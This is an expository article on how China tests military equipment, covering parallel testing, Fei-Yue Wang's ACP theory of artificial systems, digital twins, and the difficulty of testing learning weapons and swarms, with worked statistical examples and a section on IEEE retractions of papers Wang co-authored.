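# Parallel testing, digital twins and simulation-based evaluation of intelligent equipment in China

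## How China tests military equipment, and why learning systems strain the method

Parallel testing runs a real machine alongside a simulated counterpart so that engineers can use the results of each to correct the other. Chinese researchers developed it for self-driving vehicles, drawing on "parallel intelligence", the work of Fei-Yue Wang at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Writers in Chinese defense journals have since proposed it, mostly under the name "parallel experiment", for unmanned weapons, drone swarms and command software. They discuss it together with digital twins (models of particular objects that engineers keep up to date with data from those objects) and test ranges that connect real equipment to simulators.

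The military proposals are meant to improve an existing official process, *shiyan jianding* (test and evaluation). Through this process, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, tests equipment and judges whether it is fit for approval, service or further use.

### The three stages

The rules for this process date from 2022. Xi Jinping signed the order as chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. Xinhua's *Xi signs order on military equipment assessment* (2022) says the rules have 56 articles in 11 chapters and took effect on 10 February. Grevatt (2022), writing for the defense publisher Janes, says Xi signed the order that day. Grevatt gives the title in English as "Regulations on the Test and Appraisal of Military Equipment", while Xinhua uses "experiment and assessment".

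Equipment goes through three stages of testing. In the performance test, engineers check a new design against the technical figures in its requirements (range, speed, accuracy, failure rate), mostly under conditions they control and record.

*国外电子战装备作战试验的发展及启示* (Wang, 2019) defines the operational test as a trial of effectiveness and suitability in a near-combat environment and against opposition. The paper comes from a PLA unit and covers how foreign forces test electronic-warfare equipment. Opposition matters because a jammer has to defeat someone who is trying to get around it, so a perfect result on a quiet range shows very little.

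In-service assessment takes place after units receive the equipment. In *Research on the Design Method of Equipment in Service Assessment Subjects*, Zhou (2022) of the Army Academy of Armored Forces describes a form of it that needs no separate trials. Staff list the indicators they want, such as reliability, safety and ease of maintenance, match each one to something the unit already does, and collect the data there. For example, when a unit moves an infantry fighting vehicle by rail for an exercise, staff record how long the crew takes to get it off the flatcar. Because that time differs between day and night, the assessment has to cover both.

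An arrangement like this yields data only if units use the equipment they receive. The Star's *Can PLA training catch up with China's rapid weapon development?* (2026), a South China Morning Post story, summarizes a warning printed on 18 May 2026 in PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper. PLA Daily reported that some units had not studied how their new equipment works, and that others treated it as "treasured assets" and kept it locked away. The newspaper named no units and did not estimate how common the problem was, so it is hard to know how much data is lost.

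### Checking equipment against a written requirement

Suppose a requirement calls for a missile to reach 100 km. Test staff fire one at a target 100 km away and see whether it arrives. Missiles vary, so one success is weak evidence, and a sensible requirement also sets a success rate, such as nine in ten. If the true rate were 0.9 or lower, 22 straight successes would happen less than 10% of the time ($0.9^{22} \approx 0.098$). So 22 straight successes let the staff conclude, with about 90% confidence, that the missile succeeds more than nine times in ten. To show a rate above 99 in 100 with the same confidence, they would need 230 straight successes.

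This arithmetic is valid only if every missile in the series has the same design and the conditions on the range resemble the conditions that matter.

Test designers list the conditions that could change a result. Zhou calls these conditions factors and the values they take levels. Testers can't control some factors, such as terrain, weather and threat, but they choose others, such as target distance and firing angle. Four factors with three levels each make 81 combinations. An orthogonal table, a standard statistical tool for balancing the levels against each other, cuts that to nine runs. This reduction depends on assuming that the factors act separately, so that darkness reduces accuracy by about the same amount in rain as in dry weather. Zhou allows for interactions between factors, which requires more runs, and recommends only two levels per factor to keep the assessment small.

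A list of test conditions can leave out conditions that equipment meets in the field. PLA Daily (2020) reported that a brigade of the 74th Group Army took a new vehicle-mounted gun into the desert less than a month after receiving it and fired 20 rounds at extreme range in extreme weather. Two hit the target, far fewer than the maker's figure implied. The maker's technicians said this was because the target was a quarter of the size of the one used in the type-approval firing, the trial that had settled the design. They said the gun would get good results in easier conditions.

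The brigade kept the range, target and weather requirement the same. By evening a battalion commander had traced the misses to a step in which the crew re-aimed the gun by hand. The gun aims and corrects itself automatically, and the manual step, which the crew performed as a safeguard, was adding error. The next day, without that step, the hit rate rose above 86%. That figure deserves some caution, because the newspaper favours success stories and doesn't report how many rounds were fired on the second day. Target size, which the technicians had blamed, turned out to matter much less than the use of a manual drill with an automatic gun.

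A PLA Daily report of 20 April 2026 describes a similar dispute over uncrewed equipment. *Clean, Intelligent and Information-Based*, an analysis of the report by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, says that a deputy brigade commander in the 82nd Group Army tested mine-clearing equipment on ground covered with barbed wire, tetrahedral obstacles and trenches. The manufacturer had expected flat ground, and one of its technicians took the officer aside and asked him to "ease up". The equipment had trouble communicating in complex terrain and coordinating with the crewed vehicles that accompanied it. The officer answered that lowering the standard to get a pass would waste money and could lead to deaths in combat.

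The newspaper did not name the equipment, and the Takshashila Institution's suggestion that it was an autonomous ground vehicle is a guess. Its reading that the PLA has probably fielded substandard equipment before is also a guess, though the report does mention people who faced discipline for accepting meals from factory staff and overlooking faults. These seem to be familiar failures. A communications link can drop out in rough country whether or not the equipment uses machine learning, and a conventional trial finds the fault if it is held in that terrain.

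### What changes when the equipment learns

Engineers write most software as explicit rules. To build a learning system, they instead adjust a general-purpose model, usually a neural network, on examples until its outputs are good enough. Any rules it follows are spread across many numbers that no one wrote individually. Chinese military writers tend to use "intelligent equipment" loosely, for both learning systems and more conventional automation.

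To test such a system, staff need scenarios, which describe the place, the participants, what they do, and the conditions. In one scenario, for example, a drone approaches a village at dusk, with two trucks and a tractor on the road and smoke drifting across. Unspecified behavior is whatever the system does in situations that no requirement or test scenario describes.

Nobody fires a gun at every temperature in testing, but test staff can accept the gaps because physical performance mostly changes smoothly. If a gun shoots well at 0 °C and at 30 °C, it will almost certainly shoot well at 15 °C. An image recognizer that has learned from examples offers much weaker grounds for filling in the gaps. It may pick out a truck in full sun and again in rain, then miss the same truck in full sun on a wet road, because the failure depends on a combination of conditions. Twenty yes-or-no conditions,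 far too few to describe a battlefield well, make 1,048,576 combinations. An orthogonal table can cover all twenty conditions in 24 runs if it ignores interactions between them, but a system whose faults depend on those interactions can pass all 24 runs with the faults undetected.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *智能化武器系统中软件保障发展趋势探究*, a paper on maintaining the software in intelligent weapons, write that limits of site, cost and safety keep live trials from covering extreme conditions and edge cases. As a result, they write, some software defects appear only in combat. They also list a change of setting among the causes of software failure. Unlike a bearing that wears out, a program can fail in a new setting even if its code has not changed.

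Retraining undermines the assumption that every trial tests the same design. Conventional software has a milder form of this problem. Chen and colleagues observe that software does not wear out, that it can be repaired only by changing the program, and that a change improves reliability only if it introduces no new fault. But engineers can see which lines of a conventional program changed and repeat the tests that depend on them. Retraining a network may change most of its parameters at once, leaving no short list of affected functions to retest.

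Chen and colleagues' own example of successful learning shows the difficulty. They report that Russian developers used battlefield data to improve the Lancet-3, a drone that dives on its target and explodes, raising its accuracy in recognizing armored vehicles from 65% at first to 89% in 2025. They give no test conditions for either figure. Even if both figures are right, they are averages, so the newer model could do much better on tanks in open fields and worse on tanks under netting, and trials of the old model would not reveal this. Strictly, each new version would need its own 230 clean firings, as in the missile example.

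Developers can finish all the training before the trials, then freeze the system and treat it as one fixed design, so that the usual calculations apply again. This works only as long as the PLA is willing to leave the system unchanged, and there is pressure to update it. Takshashila Institution's *Interest Groups as Iterative Units* quotes a PLA Daily commentary of 16 June 2026 calling for units to capture problems promptly during training and feed first-hand data back into upgrades. This is how in-service assessment should work for a gun, but when a learning system is upgraded with that data, the test record that justified fielding it becomes more out of date. How much that matters depends on how often the system is updated and how much it costs to repeat the trials, which is expensive with present methods.

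Swarms are hard to test even when their software is frozen. Each drone responds to its neighbors, so a gust, a late radio message or a slightly different launch order can change which drone goes where, and the change spreads through the swarm. Two runs under the same orders may end with different formations and different drones on different targets. Testers can still calculate a valid mission success rate, but each data point requires launching the whole swarm. The success rate also doesn't show the rare run that goes badly wrong, the kind commanders most want to know about. Finding the cause of a failure is difficult too. According to Chen and colleagues, the computer aboard a single drone can do little more than collect simple flight data, so a remote server has to analyze faults in the swarm's cooperation, which takes seconds when combat allows only milliseconds. Several Chinese groups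 have proposed test schemes specifically for swarms.

### Moving tests into software

A simulation replaces the equipment, its surroundings or both with a computer model. Test staff can routinely simulate a million combinations of conditions, far too many to test with live firings. They can also rerun a scenario each time the equipment is retrained, and launch a simulated swarm ten thousand times without losing a drone.

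In *Digital Testing and Evaluation*, a review in the Chinese *Journal of System Simulation*, Sun and Zheng (2025) treat this as a change of paradigm. They trace how testing techniques changed along with the objects being tested, from "physical testing and evaluation" on real articles, through digital testing, toward what they call "intelligent testing and evaluation". Their account of the digital stage covers designing the test, building the models, running the test and applying the results. The remaining obstacles they discuss involve theory, trained people and standards as well as technology. They use "intelligent" to describe the testing rather than the equipment being tested, so progress in automating tests does not by itself show that anyone can test a learning weapon.

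Authors within the PLA's test system also call for digital testing. In *数字化试验仿真模型验证方法验证分辨率研究*, Ning (2025), an engineer at the Huayin ordnance test center, calls digital test and evaluation an urgent need. In *Reflection on the digital transformation needs of equipment testing and appraisal*, Tang (2024), from another PLA unit, wants evaluation that combines virtual and real trials across all stages. But a simulation contains only what its builders put in. If nobody thought of the wet road, it may well be missing from the simulation, just as it was from the test range. Ning's paper is about simulation credibility, meaning how far test staff can rely on a simulation's results for a stated purpose.

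The open literature shows what Chinese engineers want more clearly than what they have. Sun and Zheng offer concepts, as does Tang. Zhong, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *信息化战争条件下的数字化装备试验发展*, report a simulation demonstration in which they built a digital test platform for one unnamed item of equipment and found it quicker and cheaper than live trials. *基于使命工程的体系试验数字化设计方法*, on designing tests of several systems together, uses a single unnamed joint trial as its worked example. Ning goes somewhat further, with numerical tests and an application to a laser-guided anti-tank missile in a simulation that combines real and virtual parts. The public record of field trials of complete equipment is PLA Daily, whose reporters withhold the equipment's designation and write to encourage the troops.

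## The ACP approach: artificial systems, computational experiments and parallel execution

Fei-Yue Wang developed the theory behind parallel testing by working on civilian problems, beginning with city traffic. The gun brigade in the desert could repeat its firing the next day under much the same conditions, but a city government can't repeat a trial of a new traffic rule that way, because people will have changed their habits by the second one.

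Wang earned his doctorate at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in 1990 and then taught at the University of Arizona, according to a biography from the IEEE Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society (2025). He founded a center for intelligent control at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation in 1999. His first article on the method, "Parallel system methods for management and control of complex systems", appeared in 2004 in the Chinese journal *Control and Decision*. Another of his 2004 articles, in *Complex Systems and Complexity Science*, has "artificial societies, computational experiments, and parallel systems" in its title. The abbreviation ACP comes from these three terms, with "parallel execution" replacing "parallel systems".

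*Parallel Control* (Wang, 2013), a longer account, starts from two properties of complex systems. Nobody can work out the behavior of the whole by analyzing the parts separately, or determine it in advance over a wide range of time or space with finite resources. People are a large part of the reason. If the radio forecasts a jam, drivers take another road and the jam may not happen. Wang calls such systems "Merton systems", after the sociologist Robert Merton, who described the self-fulfilling prophecy.

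He gives four reasons why researchers often can't experiment on such systems: a trial may cost too much, break the law, put other people's interests or lives at risk, or change the conditions so that no one can repeat it. He proposes running the experiments on a computer instead.

### The three parts

An artificial system is a computer model of a place or organization, including the people in it. Wang's example is an artificial transportation system. Its builders enter each district's population, shop locations, company working hours and school closing times, and the program calculates the resulting traffic. Wang started this way partly because traffic agencies in China often kept their data from researchers. He also argues that recorded traffic shows only effects. For example, a road sensor counts cars at 4:30 p.m., but the artificial system also includes the school where the drivers are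 picking up children.

Wang compares building such a model to making a computer game. He wants the model to constantly take in data from the web and sensors until its structure and behavior develop independently of the original design. He thinks this independence separates the model from ordinary simulation, and he likens the model to the animals used in drug trials. Military authors have applied the idea to artificial combat forces.

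Computational experiments are designed series of runs on the artificial system. Cui, Zheng and colleagues (2013), in *Researches and Applications of Computational Experiments*, divide the work into building the model, designing the experiment and carrying it out. For example, a city comparing three school closing times and three bus frequencies would have nine settings to test. The simulated residents choose their routes partly at random, so one run per setting proves little. Researchers might run each setting 50 times to see how much of the difference between settings comes from chance.

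Researchers can control, observe and repeat these experiments, which is Wang's argument for using them, but repeating a run in the same program checks only that program.

Parallel execution connects the artificial system to the real one while both are running. Data from the real system correct the artificial one, and results from the artificial system guide the people or controllers running the real one. Wang describes three modes that need different degrees of connection. In training, the artificial system can differ a lot from the real one and needn't run at the same time. In "experiment and evaluation", which is closest to equipment testing, the two have to interact to some extent. In control and management, they should interact in real time. One real system can also have several artificial counterparts, for example a mirror image, an idealized version and one for rehearsing emergencies.

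### The loop in symbols

Wang draws parallel execution as a block diagram. Let $x_t$ be the state of the real system at step $t$, $z_t$ the state of the artificial system, $u_t$ the control that the operators choose, and $\theta_t$ an adjustable parameter of the artificial system, such as a reaction time. One pass through the loop goes as follows.

1. Measure $x_t$ and set $z_t$ to match it.
2. For each candidate control $u$, run the artificial system forward, $z_{t+1} = G(z_t, u, \theta_t)$, and work out the cost $J(u)$ of the result. If chance plays a part, run it many times and take the average.
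3. Apply the control with the lowest cost, $u_t = \arg\min_u J(u)$, to the real system, and measure $x_{t+1}$.
4. Work out the value $m_{t+1}$ of the adjustable number that the measurement implies, and update the model with $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\,(m_{t+1} - \theta_t)$. The constant $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far one new measurement moves the model.

Suppose two trucks are driving in convoy at 20 m/s (72 km/h), an empty one in front and a loaded one behind. Once its brakes are on, the empty truck stops in 40 m and the loaded one in 50 m. The loaded truck begins to brake $\theta$ seconds after the empty one and covers $20\theta$ meters in that time. In an emergency stop, the trucks therefore touch if the gap between them is $20\theta + 10$ meters or less.

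The control is the gap, which the operators can set to 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 m. A shorter convoy is better, so the cost is the length of the gap plus a huge penalty for a collision. Engineers guess at first that the delay is 0.5 s. In fact it is 0.9 s, and they measure it correctly each time the trucks brake gently. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the loop runs like this:

| Round | Delay in the model (s) | Gap at which the modeled trucks touch (m) | Gap chosen (m) |
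|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 25 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 24 | 25 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 26 | 30 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 27 | 30 |

In an emergency stop the real trucks touch at a gap of 28 m, so the gaps in the first two rounds are too short to prevent a collision. The loop corrects this error only after the convoy has driven at those unsafe gaps. With $\alpha = 1$ the engineers would have reached the 30 m gap after one measurement, but with a noisy sensor the gap would change erratically with every reading.

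So far the engineers have only made the model resemble the trucks. They can also use it to try an arrangement the convoy doesn't use, such as putting the loaded truck in front. The truck behind then has the better brakes, and even with a 0.9 s delay an emergency stop shortens the gap by only about 8 m, so a 10 m gap is just enough. If the drivers then swap places, they change the real convoy to resemble the model.

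### Copying reality and offering alternatives to it

Wang emphasizes this second use most. The aim of parallel control, he writes, is for the real system to approach the artificial one, rather than for the artificial system to approximate the real one. In ordinary control engineering, the model depends on the process it describes, and engineers improve it by making it fit better. An artificial society is "independent" and describes the state that managers want to reach. He adds that this independence is a matter of degree, and that most systems lie between a simple machine and a society. Similarly, he recommends simulation where there is something real to imitate and computational experiments where there isn't.

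Parallel execution has a clear precedent in adaptive control, where engineers may write a reference model of how they want, say, an aircraft to respond to the stick, and the controller adjusts itself until the aircraft responds that way. Wang presents parallel execution as an extension of this and of predictive control, which tries out actions on a model before choosing one. He says that many researchers have already gone about a step and a half of ACP's three steps. His additions are modeling people, using several artificial systems at once, and insisting on completing all three steps together.

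For managing traffic, an artificial city that differs from the real one can still be useful as a goal. Test and evaluation needs a closer match, because test staff want to know whether the missile they have will hit its target, and a simulated missile that flies better than the real one would mislead them. Even the truck swap worked only because the model had the right stopping distances and delay. If the loaded truck had needed 35 m to stop instead of 50, putting it in front could have caused the crash that the swap was meant to prevent. An alternative to reality is worth trying only if the model is accurate in the respects that the alternative depends on, and Wang sets no standard for how accurate it has to be.

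### Digital quadruplets

Wang and his colleagues later sorted the work of artificial systems into three kinds of intelligence. Descriptive intelligence models what a system does, predictive intelligence estimates what would happen after a given action, and prescriptive intelligence recommends an action. These three kinds correspond roughly to the three parts of ACP.

*Defining Digital Quadruplets in the Cyber-Physical-Social Space for Parallel Driving* (Liu, Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2020) applies the ACP approach to self-driving cars. Each real car has three virtual "guardian angels": a descriptive, a predictive and a prescriptive car. Together the four are called digital quadruplets, a name that echoes the digital twin, which pairs a real object with one virtual counterpart.

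The descriptive car learns two functions from recorded driving. The first, $s = F(a)$, gives the state $s$ that follows an action $a$. The second, $a = P(s)$, gives the action taken in a state. Liu and colleagues fit them so that each approximately undoes the other, with $F(P(s))$ close to $s$ and $P(F(a))$ close to $a$, and limit how far the functions can deviate from observed data. They call a model that meets these conditions self-consistent.

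The equations are hard to apply to a car. $F$ takes only the action as input, but the same brake pressure leaves a car travelling at 100 km/h in a different state from one travelling at 30 km/h. And if $P$ gives the next action and $F$ gives the state that follows, $F(P(s)) = s$ means the car's state never changes. The scheme makes better sense if $s$ and $a$ stand for whole stretches of driving, or if $P$ gives the action that produced a state. But Liu and colleagues define $P$ as choosing the action with the highest long-term reward, which doesn't obviously fit the second reading.

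Their example of a predictive car is easier to follow. It divides a quantity such as speed into bands and counts how often the car moved from one band to another. If $M_{ij}$ is the number of moves from band $i$ to band $j$, and $M_i$ is the number of all moves out of band $i$ (including those that stay in it), the estimated probability is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{M_{ij}}{M_i}.$$

Suppose a slow car stayed slow at the next step in 80 of 100 cases and sped up in 20, while a fast car stayed fast in 90 of 100 and slowed down in 10. Then a slow car has a probability of $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.66$ of being slow two steps later. For longer forecasts, Liu and colleagues raise the matrix of these probabilities to a higher power. They also let a speed belong partly to several bands, so that a car at 49 km/h isn't treated as wholly different from one at 51 km/h.

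A predictor trained only by counting moves in the recorded data assigns zero probability to any move the car never made there. This limits its use in testing, because it would rule out events that nobody has yet seen. Liu and colleagues expect to address this by running virtual cars through emergencies and extreme weather, but the predictions would still depend on which emergencies people choose to include.

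The prescriptive car must judge whether controls learned in the virtual world are fit for the road and manage the exchange between real and virtual cars. In a follow-up, *Digital Quadruplets for Cyber-Physical-Social Systems based Parallel Driving* (2020), Liu, Xing and colleagues describe the prescriptive car as a special kind of predictive car that compares several forecasts and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

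The follow-up also reports a hardware demonstration in Changshu, Jiangsu province. The team recorded the roads with lidar (laser ranging) and radar, rebuilt them in the PanoSim driving simulator, and added vehicles and pedestrians. On the road, they tested situations such as tunnels, overtaking and U-turns. A remote operator could take over a car on request, while a camera monitored the operator for yawning and closed eyes.

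Liu and colleagues conclude that the results demonstrate the framework's effectiveness. The results are plots of speed and steering angle for real and virtual cars. The plots differ, mainly because the researchers added emergencies to the virtual drive that forced the virtual cars to stop. The demonstration is decent evidence that the team could build a virtual road from a real one and run the parts together. It can't show that the cars became safer, because the researchers report no comparison of the same car with and without its guardian angels.

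### Which parts are methods, and what could refute them

Some parts of ACP are defined precisely enough for another laboratory to repeat. Designing experiments on simulations is an established practice, and the tables that test staff use to choose live trials also work for simulated ones. The transition counts are a standard algorithm, and several of the techniques that Wang lists under parallel control are standard too, such as adaptive dynamic programming, which finds good sequences of decisions by successive approximation. Each of these methods can succeed or fail on a given problem, and none of them needs the rest of the theory.

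Other parts of the ACP approach are a research program. Wang compares cyberspace to the imaginary numbers, which gave the equation $x^2 + 1 = 0$ a solution. He suggests that complex systems also need a virtual half of space before anyone can solve them. But imaginary numbers have exact rules, and mathematicians can prove that every polynomial equation has a solution once they are allowed. Wang has no such theorem for artificial societies, and he says there is no definite answer yet to what the "imaginary number" of a complex system is, so the comparison explains his motivation but doesn't help an engineer decide what to build.

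The theory as a whole is also hard to refute. A model is usually refuted by showing that reality behaves differently. But if the artificial system was never meant to match reality, a mismatch doesn't count against the theory, and if the two are meant to converge, a mismatch is a reason to continue the process. The claim that ACP manages systems better than other methods can be tested, however. A city could run its signals under parallel control in some weeks and under a conventional adaptive system in others, and compare the delays. If parallel control did no better over a fair number of such trials, in traffic and elsewhere, there would be little reason to pay for artificial systems.

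Wang's own cases do not include this comparison. His group completed four versions of a parallel traffic system between 2006 and 2010. He says the last one successfully managed taxis and rapid-transit buses in Guangzhou around the 2010 Asian Games, but he gives no figures.

The other case is a plant in Maoming, run by the oil company Sinopec, that makes ethylene, a raw material for plastics. Large Chinese ethylene plants were shutting down for overhaul every three to four years, compared with every five to six in developed countries, and each shutdown caused about 500 million yuan in direct losses. Wang's team wanted to lengthen the interval. From 2005 they built an artificial plant that included the workers and the management rules, and used it to train new staff and score employees' daily work. Wang reports that the scoring saved managers nearly an hour of meetings a day, and that the plant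 made more than 100 million yuan in extra profit within a year.

Wang doesn't say how he separated that profit from the effects of other changes, including the plant's expansion to a million tons a year. Nor does he report whether the interval between overhauls got longer, which was the purpose of the project. The plant had already set an Asian record of 79 months of continuous safe production, so it would have performed well anyway. Workers may also have tried harder because they were being scored. Wang quotes workers and managers as saying that nobody could slack off any more, and a paper scoring sheet might have had some of the same effect. He acknowledges that the approach is at an early stage and that its effectiveness needs deeper testing.

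The theory also gives limited support to the hope that virtual and real tests together can cover unspecified behavior. If finite resources can't determine a complex system's behavior in advance, then a finite number of computational experiments can't either. These experiments can find failures that live trials would miss, but ACP gives test staff no way to know when they have found them all.

### Defense and security work

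Wang's links to the defense world are partly institutional. He has been affiliated with a military parallel-systems center at the National University of Defense Technology, the PLA's main science and engineering university. His IEEE Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society biography lists him as founding editor-in-chief of China's *Journal of Command and Control* from 2015 to 2021. These positions help explain how vocabulary from traffic research reached military authors, but they aren't evidence that he worked on any particular weapon.

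Wang's own writing goes further on internal security. In the 2013 article he describes Tiandun ("Sky Shield"), a "social computing" program that grew out of research he had proposed in 2004. It was meant to support decisions on counterterrorism and "social stability", the usual official term for preventing unrest. The program follows the three parts of ACP closely. One project searched open sources for data to feed artificial organizations, another ran computational experiments on them, and a third was to run the artificial organization beside the real one during an incident or operation.

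Wang's example is an artificial al-Qaeda whose artificial bin Laden searches the web and changes his state according to what he finds. Analysts could invent an event and watch how the artificial group responded. Wang claims significant results in national security, but he publishes no test of whether any artificial group behaved like the real one. He also describes the US National Cyber Range as militarized social computing that lacked parallel execution, at least in its public part. He says that the program required models of human behavior to be 80% accurate, and that many people considered this target impossible and pointless. A test center would need some accuracy target to decide whether to trust a simulated enemy.

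### The publication record

IEEE, the international engineering institute that publishes many of the field's journals, has retracted at least five papers that Wang co-authored in *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Vehicles*. Four date from 2024 and one from 2023:

- a paper on using Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to create scenarios for intelligent vehicles, in the notice listed under Li, Miao and colleagues (2026);
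- one on language models and the metaverse in autonomous racing, under Li, Xu and colleagues (2026);
- one on air taxis and similar low-altitude transport, by Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024);
- one on "social radars" for vehicles, under Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026);
- the 2023 paper, on shared perception and decision-making between vehicles, under Fan, Zeng and colleagues (2025).

IEEE gives the same reason for each retraction, that the article did not meet its requirements for independent peer review before acceptance. It had attached an expression of concern to all five on 19 November 2024, and an expert committee then examined how the journal had reviewed them. IEEE retracted the Sora, racing and air-transport papers despite their authors' disagreement. It also contacted the other two papers' authors, who did not respond. In the notices, IEEE alleges no false data or errors in the papers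 and names nobody as responsible for the review failure. Wang was the journal's editor-in-chief from 2022, according to a profile from the Macau University of Science and Technology.

In June 2026 IEEE expelled Wang. In a notice to members, published in *IEEE Spectrum* on 15 July, IEEE announced a "Level 1 Expulsion" and a permanent ban from membership and all IEEE activities. It did not specify the misconduct, so it is unclear whether the expulsion was connected to the retracted papers.

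Besides the two Chinese articles of 2004, the founding papers of ACP are Wang's 2007 article in *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, which set out the approach, his 2010 article in *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Transportation Systems*, which applied it to traffic, and his 2013 account in *Acta Automatica Sinica*, written at the invitation of the control theorist Huang Lin. Wang was editor-in-chief of the last two journals when those articles came out. This is one more reason to want results from groups that have no connection with him, although editors do publish in their own journals and it is not evidence of a fault in the review. More recently, the computer science bibliography dblp lists a 2026 article by Wang and colleagues on "microworld models" for robots and other physical AI systems, also based on parallel intelligence.

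## Digital twins and how they differ from parallel systems

A digital twin has to match the particular object it represents, such as a vehicle whose braking the test staff want to predict, while an artificial system in Wang's sense doesn't have to match anything that exists.

### The object, the model and the links between them

A textbook from Tsinghua University Press traces the digital twin idea to a 2003 University of Michigan course on product lifecycle management, where Michael Grieves presented it as the "mirrored space model".

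The physical object is a single item, such as a vehicle with a particular serial number and a certain amount of brake wear. The model calculates what that item will do. Sensors on the vehicle send measurements to the model, and the model's results go back as a command to the vehicle or as advice to its operators, for example to change the brake pads before the next trial. Tao, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Digital Twins and Cyber–Physical Systems toward Smart Manufacturing and Industry 4.0*, describe a feedback loop in which physical processes and the digital world affect each other, and they treat real-time interaction as part of what defines a twin.

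The links can use ordinary technology. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Monitoring system for hydraulic oil pump truck testbed based on digital twin*, connected a test bed at Shenyang Aerospace University to a virtual model of it. The two exchange messages in real time over TCP/IP, the internet's basic protocols, using the common text format JSON. Engineers had relied on periodic inspections, and Wang and Wang report that the new system could monitor the equipment's health and diagnose faults. The demonstration used real hardware, but staying connected to an indoor test bed is much easier than staying connected to a vehicle whose radio an enemy is jamming.

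Many engineers use "digital shadow" for a model that receives data from its object but sends nothing back. Others call this a digital twin too, and some use "digital twin" for any detailed simulation. Testers do not seem to have agreed on a meaning either, since the International Test and Evaluation Association, a professional body for testers, tried to give government, industry and universities one definition in *Digital Twin* (2024). It based the definition on the views of organizations at its 2022 symposium.

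For test and evaluation, the link from the object to the model matters more than the link from the model to the object, because test staff can act on the model's predictions themselves. For instance, they can run the next trial under the conditions where the prediction is least certain.

### One update in numbers

Suppose engineers believe that a vehicle can brake at 7.0 m/s², with a standard deviation of 0.5 to express how unsure they are. They then run a braking test, which measures 6.2 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.3. The twin should move most of the way toward the measurement, because the measurement is the more precise of the two. The usual rule, which assumes that both errors follow a bell curve and are independent, sets the weight of the new measurement at

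$$K = \frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2 + 0.3^2} = \frac{0.25}{0.34} \approx 0.74.$$

The new estimate is $7.0 + 0.74 \times (6.2 - 7.0) \approx 6.4$ m/s². Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{(1-K) \times 0.5^2} \approx 0.26$, lower than for either the old belief or the test alone.

A vehicle travelling at speed $v$ with constant braking deceleration $a$ stops in a distance of $v^2/2a$. At 20 m/s, a drop in deceleration from about 7.0 to 6.4 m/s² increases the predicted stopping distance from 28.6 m to about 31.2 m. If the twin sends that result back, the vehicle's controller can start braking 2.6 m earlier.

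The weight $K$ plays the same role as the constant $\alpha$ in the truck convoy of the previous section, except that the two uncertainties determine its value instead of the engineers. A poor test with a standard deviation of 1.0 would get a weight of 0.2 and move the estimate only slightly, to 6.8.

The rule works only if the test measured the same quantity the engineers' belief was about. Suppose the road was wet and the test gave 4.0 m/s². The formula would return 4.8 m/s² and a stopping distance of 42 m, which is wrong on both surfaces, since the vehicle needs about 29 m on a dry road and 50 m on a wet one. A careful engineer would catch this before averaging by checking the gap between belief and measurement. Given the two uncertainties, that gap is typically about 0.6 m/s², so 0.8 is unremarkable but 3.0 is a sign that something else has changed. The engineers can fix the problem by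 keeping separate braking values for wet and dry roads, but only if somebody recorded the state of the road.

### Twins, simulations and parallel systems

An ordinary simulation of the vehicle may use the same braking equation. Its builders take the deceleration of 7.0 m/s² from the design documents, perhaps check it against a prototype, and use it for every vehicle of that type from then on. The code might be identical to the twin's, so the only differences would be where the numbers come from and how often they change.

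Distinguishing a digital twin from a parallel system is harder. *Digital twins and parallel systems* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) surveys both, largely from the parallel-systems side, since two of its five authors, including the corresponding author, worked at the Institute of Automation, where Wang's theory is based. It presents both technologies as ways to meet the same need for interaction between the physical world of manufacturing and the digital world.

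Their survey lists 14 published models of digital twins. Five are general, and the other nine are for specific manufacturing uses, such as a machine tool, an assembly process or the inspection of 3D-printed parts. Six of the 14 exist only as concepts. They describe parallel systems using the ACP approach and cite applications including a flu outbreak on a campus, city railways and police patrols against arsonists. *Parallel intelligence in three decades* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a review that Fei-Yue Wang co-wrote, likewise pairs ACP with "cyber-physical-social systems", meaning systems made up of people as well as machines and software.

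Digital twins and parallel systems are better distinguished by what engineers do when the model and the real thing disagree than by whether they model machines or people. Yang and colleagues cite work on digital twins of a human heart, a wildfire and a city, and on parallel systems for container terminals and tanks.

| | Plain simulation | Digital twin | Parallel system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model represents | Usually a type of object | One particular object | A real system, often including people, and alternatives to it |
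| When real data reach the model | While engineers build and check it | Throughout the object's working life | While both systems run |
| What engineers do about a mismatch | Correct the model or accept the error | Correct the model, or repair the object if it has a fault | Correct the model, or change the real system to resemble it |

The categories overlap because a parallel system can contain a twin. Wang (2020), in *Parallel control and digital twins*, gives equations for parallel control when engineers already have a high-precision twin. The truck convoy could work this way, with a twin of each truck supplying its true stopping distance before the engineers try out a new driving order.

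Defense writers don't consistently distinguish digital twins from parallel systems. *Digital twin technology of weapon equipment system* (Hu and Bai, 2023) explains how a twin differs from parallel and simulation systems before designing frameworks for weapons. But *Thoughts and Explorations on the Construction of Digital Parallel Battlefield* (Qian, Wang and Lu) uses "digital parallel battlefield" for a precise mapping from physical to digital space, which would be a twin in Wang's theory of parallel systems. Readers therefore have to tell the two apart by what the model does.

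### Hard cases for the definition

A model that engineers update once a year can still be a digital twin if the object changes little between updates. The definition of Tao and colleagues seems too strict because it requires real-time interaction, which rules out yearly updates. If a vehicle's braking weakens by 0.1 m/s² each month, a twin that starts at 6.4 m/s² overstates the braking by 1.2 m/s² after a year, and the vehicle needs about 7 m more to stop than the twin predicts. With monthly updates, the error in stopping distance would stay near half a meter. For a missile in a storage bunker, whose parts age slowly, a yearly inspection may provide all the data the twin needs. Whether a model counts as a twin or an outdated simulation therefore depends on its purpose.

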